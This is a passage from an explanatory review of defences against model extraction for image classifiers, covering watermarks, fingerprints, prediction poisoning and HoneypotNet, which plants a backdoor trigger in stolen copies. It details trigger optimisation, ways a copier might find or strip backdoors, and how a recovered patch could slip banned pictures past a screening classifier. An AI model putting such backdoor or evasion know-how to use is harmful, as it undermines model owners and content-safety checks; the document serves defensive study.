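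They tested the method on four image datasets against ten combinations of query strategy and countermeasure. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 58.6 percent of triggers worked in the copy on average, and 36.6 percent in the worst case. On the bird dataset, the average was 44.1 percent and the worst case 25.6 percent. MEA-Defender, an earlier watermark, averaged higher on birds, at 53.5 percent, but fell to 4 percent under the smoothing attack. The worst case is the more useful figure because an owner doesn't know which countermeasure a copier will use.

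In practice, the method is partly active because it also makes copies less accurate. Across the ten attacks on the bird model, copies averaged 38.7 percent accuracy under this method, compared with 56 to 61 percent under the four competing watermarks. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 76.7 percent against 82 to 86. Xu and colleagues count the copies' lower accuracy as an advantage. But some of the watermark's apparent strength on birds comes from substantially altering many answers, which a defence meant only to provide evidence would avoid.

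*T2S* (short for "Tuning to Survive") instead simulates the theft in advance. The owner trains a simulated copy on the victim's answers, measures how well the triggers work in it, and adjusts the victim so that they work better in the next simulated copy. The main experiments used a ResNet-18, a common image network, as the victim, with 500 triggers and 50,000 queries from the copier. On CIFAR-10, the triggers worked in the copy 99.87 percent of the time when the copier received soft labels and 97.56 percent with hard labels. Without the simulation, the soft-label figure was 3.73 percent. The victim's own accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and fewer than 1 percent of the triggers worked in a model without the watermark.

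The results were weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the triggers worked 68.68 percent of the time with hard labels. Training a smaller model on the victim's answers together with correct labels also weakened the watermark, to 73.87 percent on CIFAR-10, with wide variation between runs. This matters because a well-resourced copier is likely to have some correctly labelled data.

The smaller the share of triggers that work, the more test queries the owner needs. Xu and colleagues give the number of queries as N = 2(Z₁ + Z₂)²/d², where d is that share and the two Z values depend on the allowed error rates. If the test may flag an innocent model once in 10,000 tests and miss a copy once in 100, N is about 77.3/d², so halving the share quadruples the number of queries. The table applies this formula to the published results. Xu and colleagues' own table lists half as many queries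 for their method and its competitors, apparently because it omits the factor of 2, but this doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

| Watermark and test | Triggers that worked in the copy | Test queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN, birds, smoothing attack | 0.24% | about 13.4 million |
| MEA-Defender, birds, smoothing attack | 4% | about 48,300 |
| Neural Honeytrace, birds, worst case | 25.6% | about 1,180 |
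| T2S, CIFAR-100, hard labels | 68.68% | about 164 |
| T2S, CIFAR-10, soft labels | 99.87% | about 78 |

The table does not show that T2S is the better watermark. The T2S experiments did not include the smoothing attack, which did the most damage to older methods, and T2S requires the owner to retrain the victim model, which Neural Honeytrace does not. All of these results come from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well a watermark would survive in a copied language model.

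### Fingerprints and private training data

Some forms of proof, such as fingerprinting, don't require the owner to plant anything in the model. The owner collects inputs that the victim model gets wrong in unusual ways, often ones close to the boundary between two classes, and checks whether the suspect model makes the same errors. This works for models already in use and doesn't affect customers. But the owner has to rule out coincidence, since models with similar designs and training data often make the same mistakes without any copying.

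Dataset inference checks a suspect model for traces of the victim's training data. A model is usually more certain about examples it was trained on than about new ones, and a copy can inherit some of this certainty through the victim's answers. The owner takes some private training examples and an equal number of similar examples that were not used to train the victim, then measures how much each must change before the suspect's answer changes. If the private examples consistently need larger changes, the suspect probably derives partly from the private data. The formal test in *Dataset Inference* (2021) either confirms theft or is inconclusive, so it cannot clear a suspect.

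This evidence is harder to remove than a watermark because it comes from the same knowledge the copier wants. But the evidence is weaker when the data is less private. Two companies that both train on public web pages will share many examples, so a test on those pages would show little about copying. The owner must also show some of the private data to whoever runs the test.

### Is proof after the theft worth having?

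The main objection to all these methods is that the copier already has the model by the time the owner can prove anything. Each method also needs access to the suspected copy. An owner can test a copy that is on sale by becoming a customer, but a firm might use its copy only internally, for example to sort its own photographs. Szyller and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that a copy on public sale does the victim the most commercial damage. That may be true for a classifier, but it is less convincing when a laboratory uses a private copy to produce training data for its next model. T2S partly addresses this problem. Its watermark survived almost intact when the researchers extracted a second copy from the first, so a public model derived from a private copy might still carry the watermark.

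The usual reply is that proof can be valuable even if it doesn't prevent copying. If a contract forbids customers to train rival models on the answers, a watermark linked to an account helps to show who broke it. In a lawsuit, a court may order the defendant to let an expert examine a private model, although the owner first needs enough evidence to bring the case. A government can sanction a company that the owner's courts can't reach, and its case is stronger if outsiders can repeat the test. The accusations of 2026 lacked evidence of this kind. A successful watermark test on the finished model would have answered researchers' doubts about the Kimi K3 claim much better than another count of exchanges. To make the test convincing, the owner would need to deposit the triggers with a third party beforehand, since anyone can find 50 unusual answers in a model afterwards and claim to have planted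 them.

Even a conclusive test shows only that a model learned from the victim's answers, not how its maker got them. The account linked to a watermark could belong to a proxy service that resold the transcripts, and the model's maker could say it bought them in good faith. Proof is most useful against a company that sells its copy openly, bought its access directly and does business in a country where the owner could win a lawsuit against it. It is much less useful against a copier who keeps the model private and works through resellers abroad.

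## How can changed answers make a classifier harder to copy?

An owner who doesn't want to wait for proof of a theft can give less detail, mislead the copier about the less likely classes, answer unusual queries wrongly, or require users to do some computation before they get correct answers. Each of these also makes the service worse for honest users in some way.

### Less detail, and noise that keeps the top label

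The mildest change is to give less detail. Suppose a classifier scores the husky photograph 0.7031 for dog, 0.2478 for wolf and 0.0491 for fox. Rounding to two decimal places hides almost nothing from someone copying the model. Rounding to one gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.0, which removes the fox score but still shows that the animal looks a little like a wolf. Returning only "dog" hides that too, and customers who only want the top class lose nothing.

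Orekondy and colleagues measured how much protection an owner gets by returning only the top label. They copied image classifiers with 50,000 queries each, using Knockoff, the attack that sends photographs from an unrelated collection. Withholding the probabilities reduced the substitute's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by 23.4 points on the dataset of 200 bird species. One likely reason is that 50,000 labels provide about 5,000 examples for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes but only 250 for each bird species, so copying the bird model depends more on the information in the other probabilities.

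An owner can also keep the top label correct and make the other probabilities misleading. Lee, Edwards and colleagues did this in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018). They added a final layer to the network that shifts the probabilities in the direction that would most increase the substitute's training error. When Orekondy's group tested this layer on handwritten digits, it mostly made the probabilities more even. The average entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was 3.02 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of ten equal probabilities.

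A copier can defeat this noise by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top label alone. In Orekondy's test on CIFAR-10, a substitute trained this way was nearly as accurate as it would have been without any defence. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also concludes that the method fails against copiers who use only the top label. No defence that always keeps the top label correct can protect a model better than returning that label by itself.

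### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy's group proposed prediction poisoning, which gives up the guarantee of a correct top label. The owner chooses the altered probabilities by estimating how they would affect a substitute model's training.

Each training step moves a model's weights in some direction, raising some and lowering others. The true answer y would push the substitute's weights one way, and an altered answer ỹ would push them another. The owner looks for the ỹ that makes the angle between these directions as large as possible, by maximising

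‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

y and ỹ are lists of probabilities, one for each class. G is a table with a row for each class and a column for each of the substitute's weights. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of that class's probability changes as that weight increases. Gᵀy is the push on the weights from the true answer, and Gᵀỹ is the push from the altered one. Dividing each by its length, written ‖ ‖, leaves only its direction. The whole expression equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two pushes, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 4 when they are opposite. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and the absolute changes must sum to no more than a budget ε, which can be at most 2.

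The owner can't see the copier's model, so they calculate G on a stand-in model. An untrained network with random weights worked best in the experiments. For each class, the owner tries the answer that puts all the probability on that class, and picks the one, y\*, that gives the largest angle. The owner returns the blend ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy\*, with α as large as the budget allows.

In the husky example, suppose the stand-in's only weights are its three class scores and it starts at one third for each class. The true answer (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) pushes the scores by (0.37, −0.08, −0.28). A pure "dog" answer would push them in a direction 17 degrees away from this, a pure "wolf" answer 103 degrees and a pure "fox" answer 137 degrees, so y\* is fox, or (0, 0, 1). The total difference between y and y\* is 1.9. With a budget of 0.5, α is 0.5/1.9, or about 0.26, and the owner returns (0.52, 0.18, 0.30).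 The top label is still "dog", but the push is now (0.18, −0.15, −0.03), which is 38 degrees away from the true push and lowers wolf more than four times as strongly as fox.

A budget of 1 gives (0.33, 0.12, 0.55) and turns the push by 108 degrees, so this training step makes the substitute worse. But an honest customer who sends the same photograph now gets "fox" as the top label. In this example, the top label changes once the budget passes about 0.75.

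Reversing the substitute's learning is harder with real networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 1, the average angle was 25 degrees, even though the owner in that test knew the substitute's exact weights. An angle of that size slows the substitute's learning but doesn't reverse it. The average exceeded 90 degrees only at the maximum budget of 2, which no customer would tolerate.

Slower learning still made copies built with Knockoff much less accurate. On handwritten digits, the copy's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 69.8 percent, while the owner's model lost less than one point. On the bird dataset, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 41.9 percent, and the owner's model lost two points. However, the owner of the bird model could have protected it about as well by returning only the top label, without losing any accuracy.

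Orekondy's group then tried to beat their own defence. A copier gained nothing by sending each photograph several times or by training a different kind of network. Using many accounts shouldn't help either, because the owner alters each answer without looking at earlier queries. The best countermeasure was again to keep only the top label, but the CIFAR-10 substitute was still nine points less accurate than without the defence, because some of the top labels were wrong.

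The defence is also slow, since the owner has to calculate G for every query. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that a system built only to make predictions may lack the hardware for this. *How to Steer Your Adversary* improves a different part of the method by replacing the search over single classes with an algorithm that provably finds the best answer for a closely related objective. This changes the copier's training steps more than the original method does.

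### Wrong answers for unusual queries

The adaptive misinformation that Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed is meant to alter only answers to queries unlike the training data. The user receives

y′ = (1 − α) f(x; θ) + α f̂(x; θ̂), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

In this formula, x is the query and f is the victim model, with weights θ. The second model, f̂, has weights θ̂, and the owner trains it to give the correct class a low probability. y_max is the highest probability the victim gives any class for that query. The threshold τ separates ordinary queries from unusual ones, and ν controls how sharply the answer shifts from one model's output to the other's.

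The formula blends every answer, but Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes it work almost like a switch. If y_max is 0.01 above τ, α is about 0.00005 and the user gets the victim's answer almost unchanged. If it is 0.01 below, α is about 0.99995 and the user gets the false one.

An image counts as "unusual" when the victim model gives no class a high probability. To make this a better test, the owner also trains the victim to give all classes roughly equal probabilities on images from an unrelated collection. But an honest customer's photograph may also be hard to classify. With τ at 0.8, the husky photograph, which has a y_max of 0.70, would get an answer from a model trained to avoid "dog". Raising τ catches more copiers but also more customers like this one. The paper says in one place that lowering τ catches more copiers, but its formula shows the opposite.

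Kariyappa and Qureshi compared adaptive misinformation with prediction poisoning on photographs of 17 kinds of flower. They used settings at which honest customers got about 91 percent accuracy under either defence, down from 98.2 percent with no defence. The Knockoff substitute reached 14.3 percent accuracy under adaptive misinformation and 63.6 percent under prediction poisoning. An owner might more readily accept the trade-off in the paper's headline result, where the substitute was up to 40 percent less accurate and the owner's model lost less than half a percent of its accuracy.

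Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the difference to how much of the truth each false answer contains. Prediction poisoning mixes the true probabilities into every answer. On digits and flowers, a copier could still train a substitute with close to 50 percent accuracy even when the alterations were strong enough to reduce the owner's accuracy to zero. Adaptive misinformation replaces the whole answer, so it reveals much less. But it wouldn't work for a model with only two classes, because a copier could infer the right class from an answer that avoids it.

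A copier who has plenty of photographs like the owner's gets correct answers. A copier without such photographs could try to identify the false answers by their confidence levels and discard them. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that this would leave the copier with few useful answers, so the copier would need to make many more queries. They add that the owner could adjust the two models to give answers with equal confidence.

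### Charging computing time instead

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a proof-of-work defence that leaves every answer correct. Before releasing an answer, the server sends the user's computer a string of characters. The computer must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zeros in binary. It can only try one ending after another, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the expected work. The server needs just one hash to check the result.

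To set the number of zeros, the owner trains many models on parts of the training data (250 for handwritten digits) and has them vote on each query. A query counts as revealing little about the data if the models nearly all agree, and as revealing more if they disagree. The server adds up how much each user's queries have revealed and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

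The table gives some of the published figures. The honest client sends random photographs of the kind the model was built for. MixMatch is an attack that sends similar photographs and also trains on an equal number of unlabelled ones. The accuracy column shows how accurate a substitute model would be if it were trained on the answers each client receives.

| Classifier and client | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Increase | Substitute's accuracy |
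|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, honest client | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 1.1 times | 98.4% |
| Digits, Knockoff | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 289 times | 98.7% |
| Digits, MixMatch | 8,000 | 59 | 67 | 1.1 times | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, honest client | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 174 times | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 1.2 times | 91.7% |

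According to the paper's abstract, the defence increases copiers' computing effort by up to 100 times, but the increase varies widely between attacks. MixMatch produced the best copies on both datasets and needed almost no extra computing, because its queries look like an honest client's. Knockoff took about 24 hours instead of eight minutes to copy the CIFAR-10 classifier, but even that would be unlikely to stop a company.

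An honest customer whose photographs differ from the training data would have to do as much extra computing work as a copier, and the experiments didn't include such a customer. A copier could also divide the queries among many accounts to keep each running total low. Dziedzic's group suggest setting the work for each query separately to prevent this, but left that version for future work.

### Training the model to resist copying

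Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER, which replaces the original model, for the harder case in which the copier's queries look ordinary. The replacement, d, is the solution to

min over d, max over f_s: E[L(f_t(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(f_s(x̃), d(x̃))]

The original model is f_t, and f_s is a simulated substitute. L measures how far apart two answers are, and E takes the average. Each x is a training photograph, and each x̃ is a cropped, flipped or recoloured version that stands in for a copier's query. The first term keeps d close to the original on ordinary photographs. In the second term, f_s learns to match d while d changes to make the match worse. The number λ is the weight the owner gives to hindering the copier. The owner trains three networks of different designs this way and returns the average of their answers.

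Cheng's group tested MISLEADER and earlier defences on CIFAR-10 against copiers who generate artificial images. The soft-label attack used 20 million queries and the hard-label attack used 8 million. The figures below are percentages for one substitute design. Gradient redirection is the method from *How to Steer Your Adversary*.

| Defence | Owner's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy, soft labels | Substitute's accuracy, hard labels |
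|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| Prediction poisoning | 94.6 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| Gradient redirection | 94.7 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| MISLEADER | 95.5 | 40.7 | 71.0 |

The two older methods barely affected the hard-label attack. MISLEADER did better, but the copier still got a substitute with 71 percent accuracy. The copier also does better if the substitute has the same design as the owner's network, which is why MISLEADER mixes three designs. The experiments didn't include a copier who adapts to the defence, which Cheng's group list as future work.

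Before QUEEN reverses a substitute's training, Chen and colleagues estimate how much of each class the user has explored. The victim model turns photographs into internal features, and a small added network maps these to points on a plane, where the training photographs of a class form a cluster. Each new query near the centre of a cluster covers a small disc, and queries closer to the centre cover larger ones. When the discs cover more than a set share of the cluster, the owner starts falsifying answers for that class. For queries far from the centre, the owner makes a milder change from the start, moving the answer towards an unrelated class but keeping the top label.

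To falsify an answer, the owner needs to estimate what the copier's model would currently output. The owner trains a set of shadow models on parts of the training data and averages the outputs of a few of them. If ŷ is the victim model's true answer and ŷ′ is this average, the false answer is 2ŷ′ − ŷ. For the husky, suppose the average is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). If the copier's model gives the same scores, the true answer of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) would push its dog score up by 0.10 and its wolf and fox scores down by 0.05 each. QUEEN instead returns (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), which pushes each score by the same amount in the opposite direction but keeps "dog" as the top label.

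This depends on the owner guessing the substitute's state correctly. If the substitute still gives each class one third, the answer (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) would train it almost correctly, because the push is only 17 degrees from the right direction. The formula can also produce negative numbers. The owner then uses the valid probabilities that point in the closest direction, and these may rank the wrong class first. Chen and colleagues report that QUEEN outperformed earlier defences with a relatively small loss of accuracy.

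They also derive how many sensitive queries an owner can answer truthfully before a copier learns too much. For a substitute with a 10 percent error rate and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 184 queries. This is weak reassurance, because such formulas in learning theory show how many examples are enough, and a copier might succeed with fewer.

### How copiers adapt, and who pays

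A copier who knows about a defence can also try to reverse it. Chen's group think the most serious threat to QUEEN is a recovery function, which estimates the original answer from the altered one. They name two such attacks, D-DAE and pBayes. A copier can run a published defence on their own model, see each answer before and after the change, and train another model to undo the change. This works best when the defence disguises the information without removing it. An answer from prediction poisoning still contains the true probabilities in diluted form, whereas an answer that gives only the top label has no probabilities to recover.

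Dziedzic's group conclude that there is "no free lunch", because active defences either make answers less accurate or give users more work. They base this on their own and earlier experiments, not on a proof. With MISLEADER, an apparent exception, the owner's accuracy rose slightly, but Cheng's group attribute the gain to combining several models, which an owner could do without any defence. The owner also has to run three networks for each query.

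The observation probably holds because a copier who sends the same kind of photographs as a customer gets the same answers. The MixMatch copies show that correct top labels for ordinary photographs are enough to train a good substitute.

The published accuracy figures also understate the harm to some customers, because they count only the top label. *Efficient Defense* gives the example of a self-driving car's vision system, which needs to know how confident a prediction is. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that neither their defence nor prediction poisoning suits customers who rely on confidence values. When prediction poisoning changes the husky's answer to (0.52, 0.18, 0.30), the accuracy figure stays the same, but a customer who uses the probabilities now thinks a fox is six times as likely as before.

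## What is "attack as defence", and does HoneypotNet achieve it?

Most of the defences in the last section try to make the copied model less accurate. HoneypotNet barely reduces the copy's accuracy, but plants a backdoor that the owner can later use to make the copy give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues published the method in April 2025 in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, and introduced the phrase "attack as defence" for this approach to model extraction.

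The idea predates the phrase "attack as defence". *The best defense is a good offense* (2017) pointed out that someone else can attack a thief's substitute model. The owner could train a "counter-substitute", an imitation of the thief's copy, and use it to design inputs that fool the copy. HoneypotNet also relies on an imitation of the copy, but the owner uses it beforehand to give the copy a weakness the owner has chosen.

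Other papers use the same phrase for unrelated methods. *Attack as Defense* (2021), for example, describes a way to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to fool a classifier. The model's operator attacks each input and measures how easily its label changes.

### Degrading, marking and backdooring

A model's owner can alter its answers to degrade, mark or backdoor a copy. A degraded copy makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs as soon as it is finished. *How to Steer Your Adversary* describes this aim as lowering the copy's accuracy while barely changing the original model's error rate or probabilities. The copier can discover the damage by testing the copy on a few hundred photographs with known labels, and may then throw it away or try another method.

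A marked copy works normally, but the owner can recognise it. A backdoored copy also works normally until someone uses the trigger.

Marks and backdoors overlap. Szyller and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a copy would remember DAWN's planted errors "as a backdoor", so Wang's group were not the first to put one in a substitute model. Each of DAWN's errors belongs to one stored photograph, but the owner can paste HoneypotNet's trigger, a small square of coloured pixels, onto any photograph. This lets the owner attack the copy as well as identify it.

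### What the owner must assume about the thief

Wang and colleagues assume that the owner can change the answers but not the photographs, which the copier chooses. Because they don't expect the owner to tell copiers from customers, every user gets answers from the same altered model. The owner may have obtained the victim model already trained, without its training data, so the method must work without retraining that model.

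The owner doesn't need to know who the copier is, which photographs they will send or what kind of network they will train. But the method is designed for copiers who choose real photographs from an existing collection. Wang's group leave out copiers who generate artificial images, arguing that such attacks often need an impractical number of queries. The attacks of this kind used to test MISLEADER needed millions of queries.

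The owner also needs two sets of photographs. The shadow set stands in for whatever the copier will send and can come from anywhere. The verification set is smaller and should contain roughly equal numbers of photographs from each class the victim model recognises. The owner can collect it by searching the web.

### How ordinary answers can carry a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training photographs and mislabelling them. HoneypotNet can't do this, because the copier's photographs never contain the trigger. An unrelated backdoor in the victim model would not transfer to the copy either, for the same reason that early trigger-image watermarks did little against extraction.

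Wang's group therefore start from a weakness that neural networks already have, their vulnerability to universal adversarial perturbations. Such a perturbation is a single pattern that, when added to almost any photograph, pushes the network towards the same wrong class. Networks trained for similar tasks are often vulnerable to the same pattern. The owner tries to strengthen one such vulnerability in the victim model so that a copy will inherit it.

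An image classifier usually works in two stages. Most of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer turns the features into a score for each class. HoneypotNet replaces only the final layer, with a honeypot layer

H(x) = W · F_feat(x) + b

F_feat(x) is the list of features for photograph x. W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b adds a constant to each class's score. A standard step then converts the scores into probabilities. ResNet34, an image network with about 21 million weights, produces 512 features per photograph. If it classifies 200 bird species, W and b together contain 200 × 512 + 200 = 102,600 numbers. The owner adjusts only these, about half a percent of the network.

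The owner chooses them by solving one optimisation problem with two others nested inside it, which is called bi-level optimisation. The outer problem is

min over H: E[L(H(x), F(x))] + E[L(H(x + δ), y_target)]

F is the original victim model, δ is the trigger and y_target is the class the trigger should produce. L measures how far apart two outputs are, and E is the average over the shadow photographs. The first term keeps the new outputs close to the original ones on ordinary photographs. The second term makes the honeypot layer output the target class whenever a photograph contains the trigger.

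The inner problems supply the trigger:

min over F_s: E[L(F_s(x), H(x))]

min over δ: E[L(F_s(x + δ), y_target)]

F_s is the shadow model, which stands in for the thief's copy. The first line trains it to reproduce the honeypot layer's outputs for the shadow photographs. The second uses the verification photographs to search for the trigger that most reliably makes the shadow model predict the target class.

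The owner works on these problems in turn because each depends on the others. The best trigger depends on the shadow model, the shadow model learns from the honeypot layer, and the owner adjusts the honeypot layer to respond to the trigger. In the experiments, each round consisted of five passes of training the shadow model, five of improving the trigger and five of adjusting the honeypot layer, in that order. After 30 rounds, the owner deploys the honeypot layer and keeps the trigger secret.

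The trigger search changes each pixel according to

δᵢ = α δᵢ₋₁ − (1 − α) ε · sign(g)

where g shows how the shadow model's error would change if the pixel became brighter. If brightening the pixel reduces the error, g is negative and the formula pushes the pixel brighter. If it increases the error, the formula makes the pixel darker. ε sets the size of the change, and α, which was 0.9, makes each new value mostly a continuation of the last. The search only changes pixels inside a fixed square. On small photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, this square was 6 pixels wide and covered about 3.5 percent of the picture. Larger photographs had a square 28 pixels wide.

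The outer problem contains a conflict between preserving the original model's answers and making copies vulnerable. The backdoor can only reach a copy through changes to the answers for ordinary photographs. If the honeypot layer answered every ordinary photograph exactly as the original model did, a copier would collect the same training data as from an unprotected model, and the copy would be no more vulnerable than usual.

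The husky photograph shows how this could happen. Suppose the target class is fox, and the trigger contains a fine striped texture that raises one feature from 0 to 4. If the honeypot layer gives this feature a weight of 2 for fox, the trigger adds 8 to the fox score. This changes the original answer of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for dog, wolf and fox to more than 99 percent fox. Suppose a different photograph of the husky, without the trigger, includes a striped blanket that raises the feature to 0.5. The fox score rises by 1, and the answer becomes (0.64, 0.23, 0.13). A customer still gets "dog", but a copier who collects thousands of such answers trains a substitute in which stripes count towards fox. A patch full of those stripes may then make the substitute answer "fox".

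Wang's group attribute the effect to shared adversarial weaknesses and don't trace it through individual features. But Xu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in MEA-Defender, where clean images that resembled the trigger images got a higher probability for the target class.

### Results on four datasets

Wang and colleagues protected ResNet34 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a dataset of 200 bird species, and Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects. The owner used 5,000 captioned photographs from the web as the shadow set and a smaller network, ResNet18, as the shadow model. The simulated copiers sent 30,000 queries from ImageNet, which is a different collection from the shadow set's, because a real owner wouldn't know which photographs a copier would use.

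The copiers used five attacks: Knockoff, two versions of ActiveThief, SPSG and BlackBox Dissector. One version of ActiveThief chose the photographs that the substitute was least certain about, and the other chose photographs spread widely across the collection. SPSG also measured how the victim's answers changed when groups of neighbouring pixels changed. BlackBox Dissector used only hard labels and erased parts of the photographs to learn more from each label.

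The table shows the results in percent. The copies' accuracy is an average over the five attacks. "Trigger success" is the share of photographs carrying the trigger that a copy puts in the target class, given as a range from the least to the most affected copy.

| Dataset | Victim's original accuracy | Copies' accuracy, no defence | Copies' accuracy, HoneypotNet | Trigger success, no defence | Trigger success, HoneypotNet |
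|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 9.5–12.5 | 57.0–78.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.6 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 0.6–1.5 | 74.4–85.7 |
| Birds | 78.4 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 0.1–0.8 | 78.3–92.4 |
| Caltech256 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 77.4–80.8 |

Every copy acquired the backdoor. It was weakest on CIFAR-10, where the success rate also overstates its effect because a tenth of the test photographs already belong to the target class. For photographs from the other nine classes, Wang's group report success rates of 52.3 to 76.3 percent. The trigger therefore failed on nearly half of the photographs it was meant to change in the worst case, which makes it much less reliable than the "universal key" the paper describes.

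Surprisingly, the trigger worked on 78.6 to 92.4 percent of photographs in copies made with BlackBox Dissector, which uses only the top label. Keeping only that label normally removes most of what an owner hides in the probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, the rate was higher than in any copy trained on full probabilities. If the same trigger failed on the undefended copies, as the table suggests, the honeypot layer must have changed the top label of some photographs.

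Customers may rarely send photographs like those. A bird classifier has no correct answer for an ImageNet photograph of a lorry, so the owner can change the label it returns without making the service worse for birdwatchers. If this is the reason, the defence would work less well against a copier who has plenty of bird photographs. All five attacks used ImageNet, so the experiments didn't test this.

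It is hard to judge how much accuracy the owner loses, because Wang's group report the protected model's accuracy only for CIFAR-10, in a plot from a test of trigger sizes. They argue that the defence doesn't harm the service because the copies remain accurate. This is reasonable indirect evidence, since a copy trained on many wrong answers would be less accurate. But copies of the Caltech256 model lost almost four percentage points of accuracy on average, which may mean that the protected model lost some too. They also didn't measure how much the defence changed the predicted probabilities, which matters to customers who use more than the top class.

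The owner doesn't seem to need to guess the design of the copier's network correctly. On CIFAR-10, Knockoff copies with the same design as the shadow model were about as vulnerable as ResNet34 copies, at 59.2 and 59.4 percent. VGG16, an older design, was much more vulnerable, at 97.2 percent, while DenseNet121 was the least vulnerable, at 51.7 percent. All five designs tested were convolutional networks, which analyse a picture starting from small neighbouring areas. The test didn't include vision transformers, which are now common and compare all parts of a picture with each other.

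The comparison with other defences is also weak, because it includes only DVBW, a method for proving that someone trained a model on a stolen dataset. DVBW's backdoor did no better than no defence, which is unsurprising because DVBW was designed for a different kind of theft. MEA-Defender, which Wang's group cite, would have been a harder test because it was designed to survive extraction.

### Can the copier find it or remove it?

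Wang's group first tested the backdoor against Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of a photograph that is enough to produce the model's answer. With an ordinary backdoor, this part tends to be tiny because the trigger alone decides the answer. With HoneypotNet, photographs with and without the trigger gave similar results on all four datasets, so the owner could probably use the trigger without being detected by this method. But a copier checking the model before release has no photographs containing the trigger, so the test shows little about whether they could find the backdoor.

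The other test used Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which makes a model unlearn some clean photographs and then recover, to find and remove the neurons that serve a backdoor. Wang's group tried it on a Knockoff copy of the CIFAR-10 model, using 500 or 1,000 clean photographs, and the trigger's success rate stayed high throughout. The method is very effective against simpler backdoors. In the experiments in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), it cut the success rate of a standard trigger from 99.97 to 0.09 percent and reduced the model's accuracy by less than one point. Wang's group suggest that their backdoor survived because it uses the copy's normal features, so there are no separate neurons to remove.

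Surviving two methods is still not a demanding test. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the field relies on toy datasets and weak threat models and often omits attackers who adapt. Wang's experiments have some of the same gaps. The pruning test used only CIFAR-10, and the experiments did not simulate a copier who knew about HoneypotNet and adapted to it.

A copier who did know could run the owner's trigger search on the finished copy, looking for a small patch for each class that sends most photographs to that class. Unprotected networks have such weaknesses too, so the search would give some false leads, but a class that needs an unusually small patch would stand out. The copier could then paste the patch onto photographs, label them with the victim's answers to the originals, and train the copy to ignore it, all without further queries. It is an open question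 whether this would remove the backdoor or only this version of the trigger.

Countermeasures that need fewer resources also remain untested against HoneypotNet. The smoothing attack badly weakened earlier backdoor watermarks in Xu's experiments, which did not include HoneypotNet. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) suggests that a copier who expects a watermark could fine-tune the copy or extract it again with different queries. A well-funded copier could also mix in correctly labelled photographs, which weakened the *T2S* watermark.

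Anyone who recovers the trigger from a copy could also try it on the owner's service, because customers get their answers from the honeypot layer, which the owner has trained to respond to the trigger. If the classifier screens uploaded pictures, for example, and the target class is a harmless one, the patch could help banned pictures get through. Wang's group write that the backdoor adds no security risk to the victim model because it exists only in the honeypot layer, but this is true only of the model's original weights. The owner could reduce the risk by training a new honeypot layer with a new trigger every few weeks, since the layer is small.

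### The trigger as proof

The owner can use the backdoor as evidence by pasting the trigger onto photographs from other classes and counting how often a suspect model predicts the target class. Wang's group suggest a threshold such as 10 percent for this rate. Across the five attacks, every copy of a protected model exceeded 52 percent, and no copy of an undefended one reached 2 percent. By the formula used earlier for watermarks, testing for the weakest of these backdoors would take about 280 queries, and testing for the strongest about 90. On these figures, HoneypotNet is a competitive way to mark an image classifier.

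The trigger is easier to dispute than DAWN's planted errors because of how it is made. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes how a dishonest accuser could create adversarial examples for their own model and present them as a watermark. Such examples often fool other models too, so an innocent model may give the "marked" answers. A dishonest accuser might do the same with a patch. Depositing the trigger with a third party in advance would not prevent this, because the accuser can deposit a patch that fools many models.

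In Wang's CIFAR-10 results, triggers more than 6 pixels wide suddenly began to work on the original victim model, which has no honeypot layer. A patch of that size is at least partly an ordinary adversarial attack, and some independent models would probably respond to it. A careful judge would therefore test the trigger on several models of different designs, built without access to the victim. Copies of an undefended victim are a useful comparison, but they aren't independent models.

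### The trigger as a threat and as a weapon

Wang's group also call the backdoor "a significant deterrent" and expect it to force copiers to abandon their models. None of the experiments tests this, which would take evidence about how copiers behave. The reasoning also has a gap, because a threat deters only people who know about it, while the paper's account of the damage depends on a copier releasing the model unaware of the backdoor. If the owner keeps the defence secret, it may catch more copiers but won't discourage any, and if the owner announces it, copiers will know to look for the trigger.

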